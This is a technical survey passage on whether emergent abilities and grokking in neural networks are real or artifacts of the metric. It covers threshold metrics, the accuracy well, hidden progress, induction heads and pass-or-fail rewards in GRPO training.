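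A third example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be the reason.

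"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also considers whether scoring explains the sudden abilities. It accepts that exact match on long answers could make small, compounding improvements look like a sudden ability, but calls this explanation incomplete because the same pattern appears on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long string to match. This objection applies only to the compounding effect, in which an answer of n tokens, each correct with probability p, is fully correct with probability p^n. Multiple-choice scoring still has a threshold, because an answer counts as correct only if the model ranks it above the other options, so accuracy can stay flat while the probability of the correct option rises.

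Wei and colleagues then plotted the cross-entropy loss of LaMDA models on six BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss fell across model sizes where accuracy, or a similar score, stayed near its floor, so the small models were changing in ways the scores did not reflect. On the three tasks that required a written answer, though, the loss also started falling faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply.

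### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues derived predictions from the suspicion about scoring and tested them first on GPT-3 arithmetic. They asked four models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and was much higher for the largest. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. For an answer of n tokens, each correct with probability p, this distance is roughly n(1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the error rate per token. On this metric, the improvement looked gradual.

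They also generated more test questions to make low success rates measurable. Every model then scored above chance, even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p^n predicts. This is strong evidence that the apparent zeros came from having too few questions to detect low success rates. The evidence for smoothness is weaker because it comes from four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the results can't rule out a sharp change somewhere in that gap. Edit distance can also improve without a working method for multiplication, for example if a model learns to get the first and last digits right.

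"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports a meta-analysis of which metrics produce emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. If the jumps came from the models rather than the metrics, a task should show a jump under every reasonable metric. The paper scored emergence by dividing the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most five of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

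The 92% figure is weaker evidence if BIG-Bench uses those two metrics for most of its tasks, because most of the jumps would then appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct check, which kept the task and the model fixed and changed only the metric. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error on probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

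They add a warning about chance findings. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combination is likely to show a jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.)

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported them. They trained small convolutional networks of increasing size to recognize handwritten digits, and ordinary accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network correctly classified every image in a group of up to five, the curve became steep. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect.

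"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" applies a threshold like those in the regression tasks above to autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The mean squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the metric was the share of images reconstructed with an error below a cutoff, certain cutoffs made the networks appear to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

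The vision experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic results are more relevant to that question. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but they expressly do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

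Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit. They rescored the written answers to three BIG-Bench tasks with every metric the benchmark provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer. The jumps appeared with every metric.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because partial credit does not make a score proportional to the error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU and a version of ROUGE also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. Even a three-word answer identical to the reference scores zero, because it has no four-word sequence.

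Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present a stronger challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They then plotted each checkpoint's scores on 12 datasets against its pre-training loss, the average loss across the training text.

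Models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss scored about the same. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, the GSM8K math word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turn at a loss of 2.2 remained. The Brier score improved before the turn, but they argue that this improvement was not a sign of ability. If the correct answer to a four-option question is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Neither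 model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress on the task.

The log-likelihood of the correct answer can also improve without the model getting better at identifying that answer. In the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options at first increased together and separated only at larger scales, when accuracy rose. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which raises both averages.

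Du and colleagues apply this argument to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, uniform guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. The smooth curves would then mostly show models approaching a uniform guess. This reading depends on whether they are right about the scaling, but comparing scores with a uniform guess is a sound check either way.

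A small test set doesn't explain the plateau on MMLU either. With 14,042 questions, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so an improvement of one or two points would have been visible. It's less clear why accuracy then began to rise. Learning the multiple-choice format could have played a part, although accuracy on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think difficulty is the deciding factor, because MMLU requires specialist knowledge while RACE supplies the relevant text.

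Du and colleagues' results support a delayed start more than a sudden jump. Once scores began to rise, they climbed gradually as the loss fell. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, which doesn't require an abrupt rise. They scored the two sets of word problems by exact match and did not apply continuous measures to them, so the scoring could still explain part of the plateau there.

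### Two clusters of outcomes from the same training

Most plots of ability against model size show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

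At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with low exact-match accuracy and one with high. As the models grew, the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from low to high. A researcher who did only one run per size could therefore mistake a change in the odds of success for a sudden new ability.

Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that every model below some size fails and every model from that size up succeeds. The plot would show one clean jump, but a second set of runs could easily put the jump at a different size.

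Exact match might have created the clusters by turning small differences between runs into success or failure. To check this, Zhao and colleagues instead scored each run by the largest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over test examples, with each token's loss calculated given the correct preceding tokens. The runs still formed two clusters. If the token losses of two runs never differ by more than 0.1, their scores on this measure can't either, so a wide gap in scores must reflect a gap in the underlying losses.

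The measure is continuous but strict, because a single bad token determines the score for an answer, so a run in the worse cluster may still predict most digits well. Zhao and colleagues' other experiments avoid this limitation by using the ordinary loss. They made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the copies' losses on MMLU fell into clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of losses on the training text had a single smooth peak, so the split wasn't a general feature of noisy training.

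One cluster had accuracy near 0% and the other had accuracy of 25% or more. Chance level is 25%, so the clusters differed mainly in whether the model had learned to give a valid answer. This is a real difference in behaviour, but it is little evidence about whether models gain knowledge of the subjects suddenly.

Zhao and colleagues found a clearer case of two competing solutions when they trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The models' ordinary losses fell into separate clusters here too. A smoother metric can't remove this kind of difference, because the networks have learned different rules.

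Results on the addition task also changed abruptly with model size. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. A cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly once models were large enough, at three layers in one series, but most runs at that size still failed. The skill therefore became possible at a much smaller size than the one at which a typical run acquired it, and a single run per size would have shown only the larger size.

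### What a smooth log-likelihood implies

In an online exchange about the BIG-Bench results, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that smooth log-likelihoods are good evidence of a smoother underlying change. In his view, the abruptness comes from the model's behaviour or its evaluation, while what gradient descent learns changes more gradually. Accuracy could rise quickly once the model's preference for the right answer is large compared with the noise, or a task with many steps could become feasible once the accuracy per step is high enough, as when the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n.

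His critic denied that the conclusion follows. If one measure of a model changes smoothly and another changes abruptly, the abrupt one might better reflect what happened inside the model. Choosing the smooth one requires a prior belief that networks only change gradually, and the critic cited a known counterexample in which language models quickly acquire a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns while the overall loss shows only a small bump. The critic also objected to the selection of tasks, because the smooth curves came from tasks on which accuracy had jumped. If tasks with flat accuracy have equally smooth log-likelihoods, a smooth curve can't be used to predict which ability is about to appear.

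Christiano replied that the bump is small because the loss averages over all kinds of text, and repeated patterns make up only a small part of that text. On text that depends on the mechanism, accuracy and loss improve together. The BIG-Bench plots compare accuracy and log-likelihood on the same questions, so averaging over unrelated text can't explain why they differ there. Christiano thought one gradual process was more likely to drive both measures than two separate processes. He also accepted that smooth changes are not always visible in the loss and that change may not always be gradual.

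Later work supports Christiano on arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the same outputs improved gradually when scored by edit distance, and that small models had measurable success rates. His account predicts both results. Ma's parity runs also partly support him, since bit accuracy was high before block accuracy crossed its threshold, but bit accuracy itself moved in jumps.

On multiple-choice questions, a gradual rise in the log-likelihood of the right answer does not necessarily show that a model is gradually learning to answer them, because log-likelihood can also rise when the model's guesses become less extreme. Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat and then began to improve, even when they compared the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess. Zhao and colleagues add that the average over many runs can be smooth even when individual runs differ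 sharply. These studies measure outputs, so they do not settle whether the internal workings of a large model change gradually.

Christiano proposed testing his view by giving someone the scoring rule and the small models' log-likelihoods, including how widely the logits vary, and asking them to predict the large models' accuracy. The repeated-sampling forecasts of Hu and colleagues, described earlier, come close to this test and were accurate for some tasks with checkable answers, but they needed small models that occasionally succeed. Du and colleagues' models did no better than guessing on MMLU while their pre-training loss was above 2.2, so there was no trend to extrapolate. However, once researchers know the loss at which one model starts to improve, it can help them forecast others trained on the same data, since models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

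## Where the loss curve hides a change or jumps itself

In most of the cases so far, the loss curve has been more informative than the accuracy curve. Kumar and colleagues argue that loss is the right metric for studying grokking, because gradient descent follows the loss, not accuracy. They also claim that a run with delayed generalization in its loss will always have it in its accuracy. Their tolerance sweep showed that a run can have delayed generalization in its accuracy without having it in its loss.

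The point about gradient descent applies only to the training loss. Gradient descent never uses the test loss, which is the curve that matters most in grokking. Weight decay also changes the weights, through a penalty that loss plots usually leave out. And because the training loss is a single number that depends on thousands or billions of weights, a network can change a great deal while its loss stays almost the same.

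### Accuracy that rises and collapses while the loss is flat

Accuracy depends on which class has the highest score, not on the size of the scores. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 0.001 on every example and gives every other class zero. Its accuracy is 100%, but its cross-entropy is 2.3017, compared with 2.3026 for a uniform guess. A network with very small initial weights starts with outputs this small or smaller, so its predictions can change completely before its loss visibly moves.

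In October 2026, Gusev and colleagues described how accuracy in such networks rises quickly, then drops, and recovers only much later. They call this pattern the accuracy well and explain it in three stages. The stages are easiest to follow in a two-layer linear network, where the input passes through two weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them.

In the organization stage, the outputs start as random noise from the initial weights, and training adds a component that points towards the targets. In a wide network, the noise partly cancels across the hidden units while the target component adds up, so the target component soon determines which class ranks first. Accuracy then rises even though the outputs are still tiny.

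The bottleneck stage occurs because parts of the network's output grow at different rates. The output is a sum of patterns, which are the singular components of the target matrix. A pattern of strength s grows in proportion to sinh(2sτ), where τ is training time in suitable units. At first this is close to 2sτ, so the patterns stay in the right proportions. Later the growth is exponential, and the strongest patterns become much larger than the others. If those patterns alone don't rank the classes correctly, accuracy falls.

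In the recruitment stage, the strongest patterns level off as they approach their target strength, which lets the others catch up. Accuracy recovers, and the loss finally falls noticeably.

In the most extreme case, each of p inputs is randomly assigned one of p outputs as its answer, so some outputs are the answer for several inputs and some for none. An output shared by n inputs has a pattern of strength √n. Its average score on those inputs is sinh(2√n τ)/√n, in very small units that depend on the width and the initial weights.

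| Training time τ | Correct score, output shared by four inputs | Correct score, output with one input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 121,000,000 | 11,000 |

The two scores are almost equal at τ = 0.1, but by τ = 5 the shared output's score is 11,000 times larger. The random errors in the scores of shared outputs also grow faster. When an input's correct output is rarer, these errors eventually exceed that output's score, and the network picks a common output instead.

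Gusev and colleagues prove that this can drive accuracy from 100% to 0 while the change in the loss tends to zero. The result holds in the limit where the initial weights first shrink to zero and the numbers of inputs and hidden units then grow together. Accuracy later returns to 100% and stays there, provided the number of hidden units is more than about 63% of the number of inputs. A random assignment uses about 63% of the outputs, and a narrower network can't match the target exactly.

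With very small gradient steps, the training loss only falls, so magnifying the loss axis would not show that accuracy had risen and then collapsed.

Further training can leave a network permanently less accurate. In one experiment, the target mapped 512 inputs to 328 different outputs. Networks with 8 or 64 hidden units reached very high accuracy early on, but after much longer training their accuracy was substantially lower, even though their squared error had fallen.

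Small initial weights aren't enough to produce a well. If each output is the answer for exactly one input, all the patterns have the same strength and grow at the same rate. A two-layer linear network then keeps its early 100% accuracy. A three-layer network did develop a well on the same task, but its learning rate was 100 times larger, so depth was not the only difference.

Depth also mattered on MNIST, where linear networks with two or three layers developed wells. A network with a single weight matrix did not, even when its initial weights were a billionth of their usual size. All three networks can represent the same functions, so the difference comes from the path that training takes. Gusev and colleagues analyse the single-layer path for idealized inputs that vary equally in every direction, which MNIST images do not. With such inputs, the network's outputs move in a straight line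 from their starting values to the least-squares solution, and its training accuracy can never drop by more than its final error rate.

The well also appears in nonlinear networks, which the theory doesn't cover. Gusev and colleagues trained a network with 8,192 ReLU units on MNIST five times, changing the initial weights and the order of examples each time. Accuracy rose, dropped and recovered in every run. In a related run, the network gave nearly all images the same few answers at the bottom of the well. Adding a trainable constant to each output removed the pronounced well, but adding one to each hidden unit did not.

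In one experiment, a network with two convolutional layers was trained on CIFAR-10. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001, accuracy rose clearly above chance (10%) and then fell back towards it, while the cross-entropy loss stayed near ln 10. Accuracy recovered as the loss started to fall. Test accuracy followed the same path, so what the network learned early on carried over to new images. With a standard deviation of 0.004, the loss fell almost immediately and accuracy had no pronounced dip. The effect therefore mainly concerns networks that start from unusually small weights.

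### Progress that neither curve shows

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task on which both loss and accuracy can stay flat while the network learns. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in k fixed positions is odd or even. The network has to find those positions. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possibilities. Knowing only two of the three positions doesn't help, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time, so the best guess is right only 50% of the time.

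Most of the networks spent a long time at chance level and then improved rapidly, in both loss and error. This looks as if the network tries out solutions at random until it hits the right one, but Barak and colleagues found several signs that it does not:

- In a million training runs, none succeeded close to the start, although a random search would sometimes be lucky early on.
- Runs with the same initial weights but different training examples took about the same time.
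- Widening the network, which would speed up a random search by running more attempts in parallel, brought diminishing returns.

They explain the learning by a small, consistent difference in the gradient. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the relevant bits. For example, a single ReLU unit might have five input bits, two of them relevant, and all five weights set to 1. If the loss is minus the product of the label and the output, the gradient averaged over all 32 possible inputs is −0.19 for the weights on the two relevant bits and +0.06 for the other three. A step against the gradient raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though one such unit could never solve the task.

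Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For a unit of this type, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so with many bits it is small compared with the noise from a limited batch. But it favours the same weights at every step, so its effect builds up. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily, which distinguished a network that was learning from one trained on noise.

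The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two wide networks that used a polynomial activation instead of ReLU, the error fell steadily from the start.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found hidden progress in a network that groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs in addition modulo 113, with weight decay, and worked out how the trained network computes its answers. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It scores a candidate answer c for the sum of a and b using waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which peak when c is correct, and relies on five frequencies w. When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions in the hidden layer that carry these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

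They then used the five frequencies to define two measures they could apply to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only these frequencies and a constant, and it measures how well the general solution works on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only these frequencies from the logits. It stays low if the network has memorized the answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the general solution.

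| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was learning the general solution while its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorized solution.

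Kumar and colleagues recommend studying the ordinary losses instead of accuracy, and they cite these plots as a precedent. However, the ordinary losses in these plots were flat while the general solution formed. The two losses that changed were measured on an altered network.

Nobody could have plotted the two measures during the run, because Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network to find the five frequencies. The measures also apply only to this kind of task, and they can't predict when the test loss will drop.

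### Separating the features from the final layer

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for a measure that does not require knowing how the network solves the task. They split a network into its final layer, which computes the logits, and everything before it, which turns each input into a list of features. Loss and accuracy depend on both parts, and a network may have good features but a final layer that uses them badly, or the reverse.

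Their main measure of the features is the critical dimension, the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries still have at least a 50% chance of separating the classes after a random projection of the features. A lower value means the classes are better separated. They tracked it in small networks that learned modular addition, the composition of permutations, and the parity of three bits out of 40.

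In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension started to fall before test accuracy jumped, which is evidence that the network was already learning useful features. About 20% to 80% of the total decrease came before test accuracy began to rise when measured on training examples, and about 5% to 50% when measured on test examples. The evidence for gradual progress is therefore strong in some settings and weak in others, since 5% is close to no early progress.

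Over the same period, the gradient for the final layer fitted the training labels much better than the test labels. This bias was usually largest after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy rose, and it was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking. Chou and colleagues conclude that the features improve slowly throughout training, while the final layer adapts quickly to the training examples before the features are good enough to generalize. This modifies Kumar and colleagues' account, in which a network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and learns better ones later.

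Chou and colleagues also examined the MNIST case from *Omnigrok*, mentioned earlier as an example of grokking without a hand-picked tolerance. That run used initial weights more than four times their normal size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Its test accuracy ended at around 80%, although a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST.

The researchers trained a fresh linear classifier on the network's features at each stage to assess the features separately. Before the network's test accuracy rose, this classifier became less accurate and the critical dimension increased, so training was making the features worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the fresh classifier, so the network's final layer was overfitting. These problems and the delay in test accuracy disappeared with normal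 initial weights and the full training set.

Chou and colleagues call this spurious grokking. The delay in test accuracy was real and did not come from the choice of metric, but it arose from a setup that damaged the features, so it provides little evidence about how networks learn under ordinary conditions.

### Jumps on a small part of the data

The reported loss is an average, so it can hide a sudden change that affects only a few examples. The best-known case in language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. When the current token has appeared earlier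 in the text, the induction head finds the token that followed it and raises that token's logit. For example, it favours "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

Olsson and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, at the same time as a small bump in the overall training loss.

Suppose 2% of tokens can be predicted only from an earlier repetition, and their average loss falls from 6 to 1 when the induction heads form. If the average loss on the other 98% stays at 3, the overall loss falls from 3.06 to 2.96, a drop of only 3% even though the loss on those 2% of tokens fell by 83%.

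To make the change visible, Olsson and colleagues used an in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of earlier text predicts late tokens better than early ones, which makes the score more negative. The models gained most of their ability to use earlier text during the same short period when induction heads formed.

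When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in the in-context learning score shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they say they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability.

Many such jumps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each of which reduces the loss on a different 1% of the data from 1 to 0 within 100 steps. If it learns them one after another over 10,000 steps, the average loss falls in a nearly straight line from 1 to 0, even though the loss on each example drops abruptly.

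Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that the loss curve hides jumps throughout the training of language models. Their first method for finding these jumps records the loss on each example separately and groups examples whose losses change at the same time. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, this grouping separated the digit positions of the answer.

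It did not separate out the skill of carrying a digit. A digit that requires a carry depends on more than one skill, so its loss curve mixes several changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split the loss by directions in the space of weights. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of a direction b to the change in an example's loss is approximately

(gradient along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

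plus a correction for curvature. They chose directions in which the loss curves most strongly, discarded those that did not reduce the loss over the whole run, and grouped examples by their loss along each remaining direction. This recovered the carrying skill as well as the digit positions.

The method assumes that examples whose losses change at the same time and in the same direction rely on the same skill. A smooth average loss curve doesn't prove that individual losses jump, because an average of gradual changes is also smooth. Distinguishing jumps from gradual changes requires separate loss curves for groups of examples.

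### A loss that plateaus and then drops

The overall loss can also jump without any threshold. In a toy model from an online discussion among AI alignment researchers, this happens when a task requires two components to both be right.

With only one component, there is no plateau. Suppose a network learns a single number x with target 1 and loss ½(1 − x)². The gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so the loss falls fastest at the start and then levels off.

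Now let the target be a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is a_i b_j, the product of two target vectors a and b. Such a table is called a rank-one matrix. The network learns two vectors x and y, and its output for each entry is x_i y_j. Half the squared error, summed over all entries, is

L = ½|a|²|b|² − (a·x)(b·y) + ½|x|²|y|²

Gradient descent with very small steps changes the two vectors at the rates

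dx/dt = (b·y) a − |y|² x

dy/dt = (a·x) b − |x|² y

The first term in each line moves a vector towards its target, with a strength that depends on how well the other vector matches its own. If y has no component along b, then b·y is zero and the first term doesn't move x towards a.

Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular to any given target, so both pushes start out weak. At first the second terms dominate and shrink x and y, which removes some random error and lowers the loss a little. The loss then stays near ½|a|²|b|² while the small correct components strengthen each other.

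For the next phase, suppose the random parts have vanished, a and b have length 1, and x and y each have a correct component of size u. The equations then reduce to du/dt = u(1 − u²), and the loss is ½(1 − u²)². The table starts from u = 0.01.

| Time | Correct component u | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.049 |
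| 6 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

Between times 0 and 2, the correct component, u, grows more than sevenfold, but the loss falls by only about 1%. Between times 3 and 5, the loss falls by more than 80% of its starting value. Nothing special happens at time 3 to start this drop. While u is small, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, so the logarithm of u would rise steadily throughout the plateau.

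Barak and colleagues analyse a network in which more than two factors must be right. The network divides the bits into k groups, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. If all the weights start at 1, the average gradient leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged, and each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1).

With four groups of 100 bits, each relevant weight w grows at a rate of w³, so it increases without limit as time approaches 0.5. The 99 irrelevant bits in each group act as noise with a standard deviation of about 10, so the relevant weights must reach about 5 before the network is right 51% of the time. This happens at about time 0.48. The error therefore stays at 49% or more for 96% of the training time, then falls to zero in the remaining 4%. Barak and colleagues prove that for any k of at least three, this final fraction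 of the training time shrinks towards zero as the groups get larger.

Tasks with several components don't always produce a plateau. In numerical experiments with the toy model, the plateau disappeared when the 100 × 100 target matrix had full rank, so that the network had to learn 100 pairs of vectors. With so many vectors, some are closer to a useful direction by chance, and the network learns different parts of the target at different times. The individual drops in loss then blend into a gradual decline, as in the example with 100 skills. A plateau came back when Adam replaced plain gradient descent.

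### Delayed loss without delayed accuracy

Kumar and colleagues also claim that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy. They define grokking in loss as an early fall in training loss, with test loss falling only later. Their main evidence for the implication is their modular-addition run, in which both kinds of grokking occurred.

The implication doesn't always hold, as a counterexample with two classes shows. At the start, the network gives the correct class a probability close to 0.5 on every example. Early in training, that probability rises to 0.99 on all training examples and 95% of test examples, but falls to one in a million on the other 5% of test examples. Later it is 0.99 on every example.

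| Stage | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| Early | 0.01 | 0.70 | 100% | 95% |
| Late | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

This run meets the definition of grokking in loss, because the test loss doesn't fall until long after the training loss has. But test accuracy reaches 95% at the same time as training accuracy reaches 100%. A few confident mistakes are enough to keep the test loss high.

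In *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy*, Ziming Liu (2026) looked for such a case in an actual network. He generated 28 × 28 pixel images, each with a blurred spot in one of ten positions, and trained a small convolutional network to classify the position. He trained it on 512 images for 100 steps, using Adam with no weight decay, and tested it on another 512.

With no added pixel noise, the test loss fell clearly later than the training loss, while accuracy showed no significant delay. With moderate noise, the loss was again clearly delayed, and accuracy was delayed only slightly. With twice that noise, the network never generalized perfectly.

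Liu's blog post is more a quick demonstration than a thorough study. An AI agent wrote the code, which Liu says still has a bug. At the moderate noise level, the test loss was unexpectedly lower than the training loss for some steps. Liu also doesn't measure the delays or check whether the test loss failed to fall at first, which Kumar and colleagues' definition requires. The constructed example is therefore the stronger refutation, but the experiment suggests that something similar can happen in practice.

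Test accuracy must be high once the test loss is low enough, because cross-entropy puts an upper bound on the error rate. Accuracy must therefore have risen by the time the test loss falls that low, but it may have risen long before. In Kumar and colleagues' run, accuracy rose at about the same time as the test loss fell, because most test answers were still wrong until then.

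## Which metrics to record and how to read them

The right metric for a training run depends on what researchers are trying to decide. Researchers checking whether a network is still learning need a measure that responds to small changes in its outputs. Those comparing training recipes or forecasting the result of a larger run need a score that they can measure on a small or unfinished model and that predicts later accuracy. Those deciding whether a finished model is good enough to use often need accuracy itself.

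### Seeing whether a network is learning

For ordinary supervised training, the minimum set of metrics to record is training loss, test loss and test accuracy, all measured at the same checkpoints. The table lists some common patterns in these curves and what to check next for each.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at chance, loss falling below that of a uniform guess | Outputs are improving without crossing the threshold | Margins on individual examples |
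| Accuracy near zero, loss above that of a uniform guess | The network is confidently wrong | Which answers it gives instead |
| Accuracy steady, test loss rising | The logits are growing | Test loss after temperature scaling, which is also a good basis for early stopping |
| Accuracy moving, loss flat | The outputs are very small, as in the accuracy well | Margins divided by the typical size of the logits |
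| Both flat | No learning, or learning that the averages hide | Changes in the weights, and losses on groups of examples |

Language models need one more check, because researchers usually calculate loss and token accuracy with the correct preceding tokens supplied. When a model writes an answer on its own, an early mistake affects everything after it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on Verma's own runs, describes a model whose loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 and whose token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3% over 313 steps of training on worked solutions. Verma still advises reading some answers that the model generates unaided, because both metrics can look good when those answers are useless.

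### When the pass-or-fail score is also the training signal

The threshold affects only the measurement in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it also affects what the model learns. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and the model is trained to increase the average reward. A flat score may therefore mean the model has actually stopped improving.

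In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes G attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient.

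If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is highest at p = 1/2 and close to Gp when successes are rare.

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 4 | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
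| 50% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Cross-entropy gives a network a usable gradient even when all its answers are wrong, but a pass-or-fail reward doesn't, because near misses and nonsense both score zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this point about software repair, where failed attempts can differ greatly in the quality of their debugging. When training uses a pass-or-fail reward, a smoother metric won't reveal much hidden progress if, in almost every group, all attempts get the same reward, since the reward is then hardly changing the weights.

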